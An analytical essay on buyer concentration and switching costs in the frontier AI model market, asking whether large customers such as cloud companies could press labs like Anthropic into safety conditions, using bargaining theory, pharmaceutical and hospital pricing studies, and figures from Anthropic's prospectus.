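# Buyer concentration and switching costs in the market for frontier AI models

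## The buyers of frontier models and the terms used to describe their power

Frontier AI models are the most capable general AI systems on sale at a given time. Only a few companies train them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people in the field call these companies frontier labs, or simply labs. Most of a lab's customers are small next to the lab itself. A few are enormous: the cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent out computing power and resell the labs' models alongside it, and also Apple, large software firms and defense agencies. (Google is on both sides of the market, since it trains its own Gemini models and also resells Claude, the model family made by Anthropic.)

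One of these very large customers might be able to force a lab to make its models safer by threatening to close its account. If so, purchasing would be a way of governing AI, alongside law and the labs' own policies. Whether the lab would have to comply depends on how much of its income the customer provides, how easily the lab could sell to someone else, how well the customer could manage without the lab, and what exactly the customer asks for.

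### How labs sell access

The most direct way to buy access to a frontier model is through the lab's programming interface, or API, which lets the customer's software send requests to the model over the internet and receive answers. The customer's developers choose the model, and the customer contracts with the lab and pays it directly. The lab charges by the token, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* defines as the small unit of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to move business customers into multi-year deals, in which they commit to a minimum spend they cannot cancel in exchange for cheaper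 tokens.

A subscription costs a fixed sum per month, or per employee (a "seat") when a company buys it. The lab decides which models the plan includes, and the user picks among them. The user or employer pays the lab and holds the contract.

In a cloud marketplace sale, a company buys access to a lab's model through its existing account with a cloud company. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the lab. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* describes this arrangement for Claude. Such sales made up 47% of Anthropic's total in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The arrangement divides the buyer's role between the customer and the cloud company. In *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic's guide to using Claude on Microsoft's cloud, the customer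 selects a Claude model from a catalogue and accepts the marketplace's terms. Microsoft, however, runs the catalogue. A cloud company could therefore threaten to drop a lab's models altogether, while any one of its customers can only threaten to choose a different model.

The contract behind a marketplace sale differs from model to model, even within one cloud. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, the seller is sometimes the developer. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists AI21 Labs as the seller of its own models, and customers accept the company's terms by using them. An older version of Anthropic's Bedrock terms also bound the customer directly to Anthropic and left responsibility for Bedrock with Amazon. When Microsoft's cloud arm, Azure, is the seller, Microsoft licenses the model under the customer's existing Microsoft agreement. For xAI's Grok models,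 that agreement also gives xAI the right to enforce its own rules on acceptable use. Microsoft's terms classify models from outside partners that Azure does not sell directly as non-Microsoft products.

People can also use a lab's model through another firm's product, such as a coding tool or a phone assistant. The product's maker usually chooses the model, pays for it and holds the contract. The person who uses the product pays the maker, if anyone, and may never learn whose model it uses. The chain can be longer. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026), from a company that sells document management software, refers customers to Amazon's service terms and then to the terms of whichever developer made the model. A hospital using such software would be three contracts away from the lab. The length of the chain affects influence. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, as reproduced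 in OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 24*, list the complexity of the supply chain among the practical limits on what a company can get its business partners to do.

The last route is the government contract, in which officials choose a supplier and the agency pays with public money. The agency signs either with the lab or with a contractor or cloud company that supplies the lab's model.

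These routes overlap. For instance, AWS's *Claude for Enterprise Premium Seats with Claude Code Now Available* announced that companies can buy subscription seats for Claude through Amazon's marketplace. The same organisation may also deal with a lab in several capacities. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times, describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and they also supply much of Anthropic's computing power. If Anthropic gave way to Amazon on some point, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the reason was Amazon's purchases, its data centres or its shareholding.

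### Leverage, outside options and switching

Leverage is a buyer's ability to make a lab do something it would not otherwise do, by threatening to withhold or move its business. A supermarket that buys most of a farm's milk has leverage over the farmer, who risks losing those sales by refusing its request for a different cattle feed. Writers on business and human rights use the word more broadly. The United Nations' Guiding Principles on that subject say a company has leverage wherever it can change the wrongful practices of another entity, and suggest that a company without enough leverage might offer incentives or join forces with others. The narrow sense is better for describing buyers' power over labs, because a lab that adopts a safeguard after friendly advice from a customer may simply have agreed with the advice.

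How much a threat matters depends on each side's outside option, the best result it can get if the negotiation fails. A tenant negotiating her rent has a good outside option if another landlord has offered her a similar flat, and her own landlord has one if there is a waiting list. A lab's outside option depends largely on its replacement rate, the share of a departing buyer's business that it recovers from other customers. A landlord who loses a tenant paying $1,000 a month and finds another at $900 has a replacement rate of 90%, so he has little to fear from the first tenant's threats. Buyers can also lack good outside options. The United Nations calls a business relationship "crucial" when it provides something essential for which no reasonable alternative source exists. A buyer in such a relationship may threaten to leave, but leaving would hurt it badly.

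Switching cost is what a buyer loses in money, time and performance by moving work from one lab's model to another's. The buyer has to rewrite the instructions it has tuned to the old model and check that the new one does the job as well. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, Charles Radclyffe, who runs a business software company, advises buyers to secure the right to take their prompts, workflows and evaluations with them as well as their data. A minimum-spend deal raises the switching cost further, since a customer that leaves early still owes the money.

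Low switching costs make a buyer's threat to leave easier to carry out. They do not always strengthen the buyer, though, because the customers of rival labs can also switch at low cost, and some of them may take the departing buyer's place.

Many buyers multi-home, which means they use models from several labs at the same time instead of making a single, final switch. A cloud account can make this easy. When Microsoft announced its partnership with Anthropic, it advertised access to both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models on one platform. Some buyers also use a router, which is software that sends each request to a particular model. A buyer with a router can move part of its work to another lab without closing an account or announcing the change.

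### Measuring buyer concentration

Buyer concentration is the degree to which a lab's revenue comes from a few customers. A bakery that sells nearly all its bread to one hotel, for example, has high buyer concentration. In the extreme case, a market has a single buyer, called a monopsonist, though the OECD notes that buyers can hold significant purchasing power even when they are far from being the only buyer.

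The usual measure is the Herfindahl index (in full, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

Competition authorities apply the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the shares $s$, to the sellers in a market, so each $s$ is one firm's market share. *Customer-base concentration, profitability and distress across the corporate life cycle* (Irvine, Park and Yildizhan, 2013) applies it to one company's customers, so each $s$ is one customer's share of that company's sales. The paper uses fractions for shares, so its index runs from 0 to 1. With percentages, the index runs from near 0 to 10,000.

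If two customers each provide half of a lab's revenue, the index is 50² + 50² = 5,000. A lab with a hundred equal customers has an index of 100 × 1² = 100. Squaring the shares gives big customers far more weight than small ones, so if the first lab's two customers provided 90% and 10%, its index would be 8,100 + 100 = 8,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal customers that would produce the same concentration. For an index of 8,200, that number is about 1.2, which is close to depending on a single buyer.

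According to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), American competition authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. They set these thresholds to judge mergers between sellers, so the thresholds are at best a rough guide to concentration among one lab's customers.

One difficulty in applying the index to labs is missing data. American accounting standards require public companies to disclose customers that provide more than 10% of sales, as Irvine and colleagues explain, but smaller customers may go undisclosed. Suppose a lab discloses a single customer, at 30% of sales. That customer contributes 900 points to the index. The other 70% might come from thousands of tiny accounts, which would add almost nothing, or from seven customers at exactly 10% each, which would add 700.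 From the disclosure alone, the index could be anywhere between about 900 and 1,600.

The other difficulty is deciding who the customer is. A lab might sell half its output directly to fifty firms and the other half through one cloud marketplace to another fifty, with all hundred firms buying the same amount. The index is 100 if each firm using the model counts as a customer, but 50² + 50 × 1² = 2,550 if the cloud company counts as one customer in place of the fifty it serves. The first figure is appropriate if those fifty would follow the model when the cloud company dropped it, and the second if they would stay with the cloud company and use another lab's model.

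### Conditions on one account and conditions on the whole lab

A safety condition is a buyer's requirement that a lab reduce the risk of harm from its models. Buyers also set conditions on price, privacy and permitted use, and a buyer might well secure those without having any influence over safety. The effect of any of these conditions depends largely on its scope.

An account-level condition changes the service for only one buyer. Under zero data retention, for example, the lab agrees not to store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Anthropic made this available to customers using Claude through Microsoft, according to an earlier, preview version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. An account-level condition can also specify where requests are processed. Verdict reports that customers using Claude on Microsoft's cloud can have their requests handled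 in a US data zone. Both of these conditions concern privacy or legal compliance, but a safety condition can also be account-level. A school district might insist on stricter content filters for its pupils without changing how the model answers everyone else.

A lab-wide condition changes how a lab trains, tests or releases a model for everyone. A buyer might require the lab to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, with access to models under development, or to delay training its next model until it has fixed a security weakness. Labs do take such steps. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, notes that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Neither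 source attributes the step to a customer's demand, and such a step would count as leverage only if a buyer had caused it.

The difference matters because the most serious risks extend beyond any one customer's account. If a model can help a stranger break into a power company's network, stricter settings on a bank's account do not reduce that danger. A delayed release is also a much bigger concession for the lab than a special setting for one customer, which takes some engineering time and perhaps loses a little revenue from that customer. A delay affects sales to every customer, so the lab has to weigh one buyer's account against its whole business.

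Buyers can also use the same leverage to press a lab to loosen a safeguard. The clearest example is the all-lawful-uses clause, a contract term that lets a government buyer use a model for any purpose the law permits, even if the lab's usage policy prohibits it. Zero data retention is a less obvious example. A company may have good confidentiality reasons for wanting it, but a lab that keeps no record of what a customer typed has less information to use when it looks for misuse.

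### What each kind of evidence can show

Bargaining theory can predict which way a change in outside options or switching costs should push a deal, but many of its models, including those that Oxera surveys, deal with prices and barely cover safety. Company filings give booked revenue and the largest customers' shares. (Press reports often give a run rate instead, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so $1 billion in one month becomes $12 billion.) Technical tests measure what a buyer loses in quality or money when it moves work between models. Usage and spending data show whether buyers do move it, but seldom why. Surveys record what managers believe about their own readiness, which they may never have tested. A sudden loss of access does test it. Only actual disputes show how a lab responds to a buyer's demand. They are few, the accounts often come from the parties themselves, and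 a lab that gave way quietly may have left no public record.

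## What bargaining theory predicts about large buyers and cheap switching

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that large buyers could hold large suppliers in check. Even if a few manufacturers dominated an industry and hardly competed, a retail chain that bought enough from them could force their prices down. Galbraith called this countervailing power. Ellison and Snyder (2010) point out in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* that, if he was right, large buyers might make antitrust enforcement unnecessary. The equivalent hope for AI is that Microsoft or Amazon could hold the labs in check without help from a regulator.

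One objection is that size alone gives a seller no reason to give in. Even a large hospital chain will keep buying a drug it needs if only one company makes it. The economist George Stigler raised another objection in 1954, arguing that Galbraith had not explained why a powerful buyer would pass its gains on to the public when it could simply share the monopoly profit with the seller. *Do Middlemen Raise Drug Costs?* (Che, 2025) studies a modern version of this problem. In the United States, large middlemen called pharmacy benefit managers negotiate rebates from drugmakers on behalf of insurers. Their size may offset a drugmaker's monopoly, but it may also weaken their incentive to act for consumers. Stigler's objection is even stronger for safety. A cloud company with leverage over a lab could use it to get a larger fee instead of stricter testing.

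Some later models do give large buyers an advantage against a monopolist. Suppose each extra batch costs the supplier more to produce than the one before. A small buyer negotiates over the last and most expensive batch, while a large buyer negotiates over a block of output that includes cheaper batches, and so pays a lower average price. But Alexander Raskovich showed in 2003 that being very large can also weaken a buyer's bargaining position. If the supplier cannot cover its costs without that buyer, the buyer has to pay enough to keep the supplier in business.

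In another group of models, a buyer's size helps it only when suppliers compete. Snyder's earlier work looks at suppliers that tacitly collude, each keeping its price high as long as the others do. A very large order tempts every supplier to undercut the rest, so they can keep colluding only if they all charge the large buyer less from the start. Something similar could happen to safeguards if the labs had an unspoken understanding that none of them would accept a certain contract term. The largest contract would give them the strongest temptation to break it.

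### Evidence from drugs and hospitals

Ellison and Snyder tested these two groups of models with data on antibiotics. The data came from IMS America, a market research firm, and covered virtually all prescription antibiotics sold in the United States from January 1992 to August 1996, a total of 132 drugs from 189 manufacturers. The prices were those buyers had negotiated, not list prices. The large buyers were drugstore chains (four or more shops), and the small buyers were independents (three or fewer). For each drug, Ellison and Snyder compared what chains and independents paid the same manufacturer in the same month for the same dose and packaging, so differences in what they stocked could not explain the result.

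Competition among manufacturers varied with patent status. While a drug is under patent, a pharmacist who receives a prescription for it must supply that drug or lose the sale, so even a chain with thousands of shops faces a monopolist. Once the patent has expired and several companies make generic copies, both chains and independents can choose among them. Ellison and Snyder also compared drugstores with hospitals. A hospital can restrict its doctors to a list of approved drugs, called a restrictive formulary, and leave off a manufacturer whose price is too high.

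| Type of antibiotic | Chains compared with independents | Hospitals compared with drugstores |
|---|---|---|
| On patent | 0.2% more (not significant) | 8% less |
| Original brand, patent expired | 0.3% less | 33% less |
| Generic with one maker | 1.7% less (marginally significant) | 15% less |
| Generic with several makers | 0.3% less (not significant) | 15% less |

(These figures are differences in logarithms, which overstate large discounts. The 33% corresponds to an actual discount of about 28%.)

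The large drugstore chains got no discount for their size from monopolists and almost no discount elsewhere. They also got none on generics with several makers, where one might expect the largest discount. Ellison and Snyder suggest that competition had already pushed those prices close to cost, leaving no room for a further discount. The hospitals got much larger discounts than the chains. Their advantage was greatest on off-patent brands, which a hospital could replace with a generic much more easily than a drugstore could.

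The hospital comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison of chains with independents, since hospitals differ from drugstores in other ways. A manufacturer might accept a low hospital price so that patients start on its brand and keep buying it at home. Ellison and Snyder also had no direct measure of how much each hospital bought. But they note that hospitals paid 7% to 29% less than drugstore chains, even though the largest drugstore chain had over 6,200 shops and the largest hospital chain had about 170 hospitals. The data left out secret rebates, which hospitals were more likely to receive, so the true gap was probably wider.

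*Insurer-hospital bargaining* (Sorensen, 2003) examines the discounts that insurers and other payers negotiated with hospitals in Connecticut from 1995 to 1998, after the state had deregulated hospital prices. Larger payers got larger discounts, but the effect of size was small. The ability to send patients to the hospitals that had offered good terms had a much larger effect.

Vivian Wu made the same comparison using Massachusetts hospital prices from 1994 to 2000. According to The Incidental Economist's *Managed care and hospital bargaining*, she estimated that an insurer one standard deviation larger than average got a discount 1 percentage point bigger, and one that was a standard deviation better at redirecting patients got a discount 2 points bigger. Like Sorensen, she found that the ability to redirect patients matters more than size, though the gap is narrower and neither effect is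 large. Ellison and Snyder summarise a 2008 inquiry by Britain's Competition Commission, which found that large grocers got discounts on store-brand goods, where they could change supplier freely, but none on the suppliers' own brands.

Other health research suggests that buyers can gain substantially by redirecting demand. In *Mergers When Prices Are Negotiated*, Gowrisankaran, Nevo and Town (2013) estimate that hospital prices would fall by 16% if patients paid ten times their current share of the bill, which would push them towards cheaper hospitals. Ackley estimates that a health plan favouring certain medical testing companies had cut spending per test by 32% to 36% by 2015. Part of that fall may have come from patients moving to cheaper companies rather than from companies agreeing to lower their prices.

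Other evidence supports Galbraith. *Insurer Market Power And Hospital Prices In The US* (2023) reports that the leading insurer in the most concentrated insurance markets pays hospitals 15% less than the leading insurer in the most competitive ones. Barrette, Gowrisankaran and Town (2020), in *Countervailing Market Power and Hospital Competition*, used national insurance claims to test whether powerful insurers restrain powerful hospitals. They do, according to Secretariat's summary of the work in *Countervailing Market Power, Hospital Reviews, and Market Definition* (2023). Size probably matters most when it makes the buyer hard to replace, which would reconcile these findings with the drugstore results. A hospital that loses the dominant insurer in a concentrated market has few other insurers to turn to, whereas a drugmaker that loses one chain can reach many of the same patients through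 other pharmacies.

A cloud company whose customers ask for Claude by name is in much the same position as a drugstore filling a prescription. It may sell a great deal, but someone else has already chosen the product. A software company that decides which model runs inside its own product is more like a hospital with a formulary. Microsoft does both, reselling models to customers who pick them from a catalogue and choosing models for its own software. These studies suggest that it would have more leverage when choosing for its own software, even if it spent less.

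However, all of this research concerns price, which a seller can cut for one customer alone. A drugmaker can give one hospital a third off and charge everyone else as before. The studies therefore support predictions about the terms a lab gives individual customers much better than predictions about how it trains or releases its models.

### When a threat works

To apply the theory to safety, it helps to consider the buyer's decision and the lab's decision separately. The buyer threatens to leave unless the lab accepts some condition, and the lab will take this seriously only if leaving would suit the buyer better than backing down. Let *v* be what the condition is worth to the buyer over a year, *q* the value of the performance it would give up by using a different model, and *s* its switching cost for that year. The threat is credible only if

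$$v > q + s$$

and only if the buyer would gain what it wants by leaving. Usually that means a rival lab must already meet the condition or be willing to. A bank that wants a security safeguard achieves nothing by moving to a lab that lacks it too. The exception is a buyer that values abstaining, such as a charity that would rather use no frontier model than one it considers dangerous. For such a buyer *q* is the entire benefit of using the technology, which for most companies would be a very high price.

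Suppose a condition is worth $200 million a year to a buyer because it reduces the risk of lawsuits and data breaches. The best rival lab offers the condition, but switching would cost the buyer $80 million in lost performance and $70 million in moving expenses. The $150 million total is less than the condition is worth, so the buyer's threat to leave is credible. If no rival offered the condition, and doing without AI would cost the buyer $1 billion, the lab could safely ignore the threat.

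The predicted price can change a great deal depending on what counts as the buyer's alternative. Gaynor and Town (2011), in *Competition in Health Care Markets*, describe a study of Southern California in which Town and Vistnes considered two alternatives for an insurer without a particular hospital. The insurer could leave a gap in its network or sign up the nearest hospital outside it. Town and Vistnes used these alternatives to measure hospitals' bargaining power and found that the more powerful hospitals negotiated higher prices. A lab whose model has no close substitute is in the same position as a hospital that an insurer cannot replace.

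The lab faces a simpler sum. Let *m* be its yearly margin on the buyer (revenue minus the cost of serving it), *r* the replacement rate and *c* the yearly cost of the condition to the lab. If the buyer leaves, the lab loses the margin it cannot recover elsewhere, so it concedes only if

$$c < m(1 - r)$$

Suppose a buyer spends $3 billion a year with a hypothetical lab that earns a 50% margin, so *m* is $1.5 billion. If the buyer left, the lab could recover 80% of the business from other customers, so it would lose 20% of $1.5 billion, or $0.3 billion. The lab would therefore accept an account-level condition that costs it $50 million, such as a separate monitoring system for this buyer, but refuse a lab-wide condition that costs it $2 billion, such as delaying its next model by several months.

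The table shows how the lab's loss changes when the buyer splits its spending equally between two labs and when the replacement rate is much higher or lower.

| Buyer's spending with this lab | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion | $30 million |
| $1.5 billion (the other half goes to a rival) | $750 million | $150 million | $15 million |

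A lab short of computing capacity has a replacement rate near 1. If customers are already waiting, it can give them the departing buyer's share of its chips, so it loses almost nothing and refuses even the $50 million account-level condition. At a replacement rate of 0, the lab recovers none of the business. It easily accepts the account-level condition but still refuses the lab-wide one, because $2 billion is more than its whole margin on the account. A buyer of this size therefore cannot win the lab-wide condition at any replacement rate.

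Limited evidence suggests that spare capacity weakens a hospital's bargaining position with insurers. In simulations by Ariel Pakes that Gaynor and Town review, hospitals with more spare capacity than their rivals earned lower margins, as expected if they needed each insurer more. Wu found no significant effect of spare capacity in Massachusetts.

Some of the replacement business can come from the departing buyer's own customers, as Prager and Tilipman show in health insurance. When an insurer and a hospital fail to agree, patients can still use that hospital out of network, and the insurer often pays part of the bill. For insurers with incomplete networks, such visits made up 10% of hospital volumes, at prices 55% above the negotiated ones, and policy-makers recognise that these payments strengthen the hospital's bargaining position. Similarly, if a cloud company dropped a lab's model and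 its customers went to the lab directly, the lab would keep those sales and no longer pay the cloud company's fee on them.

Even a buyer that passes both parts of the test may get less than the formula allows, since *m*(1 − *r*) is the most the lab would give up. A lab that negotiates well might agree to the $50 million condition only in return for a longer contract. The cost *c* also includes losses that don't appear in the lab's accounts, such as staff resignations or damage to a principle its founders care about. These losses matter when a buyer wants a safeguard removed, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Removing a safeguard might take almost no engineering time and still be unacceptable to the lab.

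### What cheap switching changes

Cheap switching most obviously helps the buyer by lowering *s*. A company that could move its work in a weekend can credibly threaten to leave over a fairly minor condition, while one facing a year of rewriting and testing can do so only over something it cares about intensely. Cheap switching also lets the buyer move, say, a tenth of its requests to a rival as a warning, which is easier to believe than a threat to close the account.

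Easy switching also gives each lab less to lose. A buyer that can use several models at little extra cost will probably do so, which leaves each lab with a smaller account. In the example, splitting the spending halves the lab's loss from $300 million to $150 million. This weakens the buyer most when it wants a condition that applies to the whole lab. Separate monitoring may cost less as the account shrinks, but a delayed release costs the lab as much as before.

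Low switching costs also raise *r*, because a lab that loses a large buyer can more easily attract its rivals' customers with a discount.

Together, these changes might let more buyers credibly threaten to leave while reducing what each threat can win. The following example again uses invented numbers. In a market where switching is expensive, a buyer spends $3 billion with a single lab, and leaving would cost the buyer $680 million. The lab could replace half the business, so it would lose $750 million. In a market where switching is cheap, the buyer spends only $1.5 billion with the lab, and leaving would cost the buyer $100 million. The lab could replace 80% of the business, so it would lose $150 million. If a condition is worth $200 million to the buyer and would cost the lab $50 million, the buyer can win it only in the second market, because in the first, leaving would cost the buyer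 more than the condition is worth. If a condition is worth $700 million to an unusually committed buyer and would cost the lab $500 million, the buyer can win it only in the first market, because in the second, the lab would lose less by letting the buyer leave.

A lab-wide condition also affects the lab's other customers. Suppose they bring in a margin of $10 billion a year, and a new safeguard makes the model slower or more likely to refuse legitimate requests. If switching is expensive, perhaps 1% of that business leaves and the lab loses $100 million. If switching is cheap, 5% might leave and the lab loses $500 million. Even without counting the cost of the safeguard itself, that is more than the $300 million the lab would lose by letting the large buyer go. An account-level condition avoids this loss, since other customers may not even know about it.

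The net effect of cheap switching therefore depends on what the buyer asks for. It should help a buyer that wants a fairly cheap change to its own service but hurt one that wants the lab to bear a large cost on everyone's behalf. Even the first buyer may not benefit if its account is so small or so replaceable that the lab wouldn't mind losing it.

This prediction has a serious exception when other customers want the same thing. If every bank has to satisfy the same financial regulator, a lab that loses one bank over a security condition cannot easily replace it with another, because the next bank will ask for the condition too. A lab that accepts the condition may even attract customers from its rivals, so cheap switching can reward the safer lab. This seems most likely for safeguards that protect the customer, such as defences against data theft. It seems less likely for safeguards that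 mainly protect strangers, such as limits on help with designing a pathogen, because few customers would lose money if their lab lacked them.

A cloud company that resells models is in a stronger position to negotiate with a lab when customers can easily switch models, since they lose less if it drops that lab, but in a weaker one when they can easily switch clouds, since those who want the dropped model can move to a competitor that still sells it. Ho and Lee (2013), in *Insurer Competition and Negotiated Hospital Prices*, describe the same tension in health insurance. More competition among insurers reduces the profit available to share with hospitals, which tends to lower hospital prices, but hospitals may also use that competition to negotiate higher ones.

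A buyer's leverage also depends on when it negotiates. In a 2007 survey of research on switching costs, the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer describe how sellers compete hard for new customers, often with introductory discounts, and then profit from them once leaving has become hard. They accept that this early competition can be fierce enough to make up for the later lock-in, but judge that lock-in more often softens competition overall. A buyer facing high switching costs should therefore demand its safety conditions before it signs, when the lab is competing for years of future business. If it waits two years, it will have less leverage because it would struggle to leave. A buyer that can switch easily can raise the matter at any time, but the lab has less future profit at stake.

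### Leaving and complaining

Buyers can also influence a lab without threatening it, by explaining what is wrong and asking for a change. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) calls this kind of complaint "voice" and compares it with "exit", which means leaving a disappointing organisation. Hirschman worried that easy exit could weaken voice. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly despite competition from trucks. The railway could fall back on public money when it lost revenue, and the customers most likely to complain had already switched to trucks.

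Similarly, the buyers that care most about safety might be the first to leave a lab for a more careful rival, and the lab would then hear mainly from customers that want lower prices and fewer refusals. A router makes this worse because it lets a buyer leave without telling the lab. If one customer's requests fall by 10%, the lab cannot tell from the traffic whether the reason was safety, price or a slow week for the customer.

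The standard reply is that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave, and Hirschman accepted this. In a 1993 essay, he argued that exit and voice had reinforced each other in East Germany. For decades, emigration had drained the country of potential opponents. But in 1989, the sudden departure of thousands of people through Hungary encouraged those who remained to protest, and the two together helped to bring down the regime. The lesson for a buyer of AI models is to combine exit with voice by moving some of its work and telling the lab exactly which safeguard would bring it back. Moving the work without explanation probably just makes the lab slightly smaller.

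### Acting together

Large buyers could also combine their accounts. At a replacement rate of 0.8 and a 50% margin, a group would need to spend $20 billion a year with the lab for its departure to cost the lab $2 billion. But a lab that lost so many customers at once would probably struggle to replace them, and if the replacement rate fell to 0.5, annual spending of $8 billion would be enough. The group would still need another lab to switch to. Ellison and Snyder conclude that purchasing coalitions may achieve little where sellers do not really compete, and rival labs might also lack the capacity to serve a coalition of this size.

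Such a group would have trouble staying together because of free-riding. A lab-wide safeguard benefits every customer, including those that refused to join the threat, so each buyer would prefer to let the others pay for switching. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that this problem is less severe in small groups, especially when one member gains enough to bear the whole cost itself. High buyer concentration could therefore help, because a few giant customers can reach an agreement more easily than thousands of small ones. Still, one giant's willingness to pay does not guarantee success. Even if the buyer in the worked example would spend any amount on switching, its departure could cost the lab at most $1.5 billion a year, which is less than the $2 billion cost of the condition it wants.

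## What filings and payment records show about who the customers are

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most detailed public account of a frontier lab's customers, although it leaves out the names of the largest. A prospectus sets out a company's finances and main risks, and a company must publish one before listing its shares on an American stock exchange. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and a week later filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which extended the accounts from the end of June to the end of September, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

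### The largest accounts

In 2025, two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Reuters. Revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion, so each spent about $550 million. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, and the five largest together provided about 25%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

Anthropic had therefore become less dependent on any one account, though its biggest accounts had grown much larger. The five largest made up a quarter of its nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion. That is $8.3 billion, or an average of about $1.7 billion each, three times what either of the two largest customers had spent in all of 2025.

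Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) also reports that customers outside the top five provided 79% of revenue in the third quarter. If the same five customers were at the top all year, their share must have fallen from about 29% in the first half to 21% in the third quarter. Their spending rose from about $2.4 billion a quarter to $3.6 billion, but other customers' spending rose faster.

Press reports in 2025 estimated that two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, brought in a large part of Anthropic's revenue. These may have been the two 12% customers, but Anthropic has not confirmed it. If so, both resembled the hospitals in the drug studies more than the drugstores, because the maker of a coding tool decides which models it offers. Cursor has since found a partial substitute. According to Sacra, Cursor's Composer 2.5 model is built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that anyone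 can download and adapt.

Contracts do little to keep customers with Anthropic, since most could leave without owing it much. Many have no long-term contract, Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Sacra. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so customers had committed to less than three months of business at that pace. Some of the $13.8 billion may also fall due years from now.

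### Everyone else

Below the top five, Anthropic's accounts get small quickly. According to Financial Express, about 250 customers spent at least $10 million in the year to September 2026, more than 1,900 spent at least $1 million, and more than 11,900 spent at least $100,000. Sacra reports that those 11,900 customers brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue for the year, while roughly 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. The 11,900 make up about 0.03% of Anthropic's customers.

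Without the top five, average spending among the 11,900 customers falls to at most about $1.5 million, roughly a thousandth of what one of the top five spends.

Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses, found a similar skew, with 1% of business customers bringing in 80% of business revenue. Its records cover only businesses that pay through Ramp. They probably also miss many marketplace purchases, since a company that buys Claude through Amazon pays Amazon.

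### Sales through the clouds

The share of Anthropic's revenue coming through cloud marketplaces rose from about a tenth in 2023 to almost half in 2026. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Reuters, and the 2026 figure is from *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026).

| Period | Total revenue | Share through clouds | Sales through clouds |
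|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% | about $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion |

ITPro gives the 48% in the last row as the share for January to September, not for the first half. The first half seems more likely, because the accounts in the original prospectus stopped at the end of June. The prospectus also gave figures for the five largest customers through September, which may explain the mix-up. If 48% applied to all nine months, the cloud providers would have handled about $16 billion of sales.

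The figures also cover slightly different companies. Reuters attributes the 2025 sales to Amazon and Google. Alba and colleagues include Microsoft in the 2026 figure, since it signed its cloud deal with Anthropic only in November 2025.

Reuters calculates that Anthropic paid the cloud companies roughly $351 million in fees in 2025, or about 16 cents per dollar of marketplace sales. The fees may have risen steeply since. Alba and colleagues report that Anthropic's fees to "channel partners" were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If all of the increase went to the three clouds, they would be keeping about 35 cents per dollar. But channel partners also include other companies, so the true figure is probably lower.

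Cloud companies also temporarily hold some of Anthropic's money, because they collect payment from marketplace customers. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of this, up from 42% a year earlier, according to Reuters. Anthropic warned that disputes or delays could hurt its cash flow. A cloud company could in theory pressure Anthropic by paying late, without removing Claude from its catalogue.

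That would probably have little effect now. The cloud providers' share of the unpaid bills was about $545 million. Even if it had grown eightfold by September 2026, roughly in line with quarterly revenue, it would have been about $4.4 billion. Sacra puts Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion then, before any proceeds from the listing.

### Two measures of concentration

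These figures can be used to estimate the Herfindahl index for Anthropic's customers. Suppose first that each firm using Claude counts as a customer, including those that buy through a cloud. If the five largest provide 5% each, they contribute 5 × 5² = 125 points. No other customer can be larger than the fifth-largest, so the index is at most 20 × 5² = 500, which it reaches if another fifteen customers also provide 5% each.

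The real figure must be lower, because the 40 million small customers bring in about a quarter of the revenue but add almost nothing to the index. This reduces the maximum to about 370. An index between 125 and 370 is equivalent to between 27 and 80 customers of equal size, and is far below the 1,000 points at which a market of sellers counts as moderately concentrated.

The result is very different if the cloud companies count as the customers for everything they resell. If the three of them split the 48% equally, they contribute 3 × 16² = 768 points, and the direct customers could add at most about 260 more. An equal split gives the lowest possible contribution from the three companies. If their shares were 30%, 14% and 4%, they would contribute 1,112 points.

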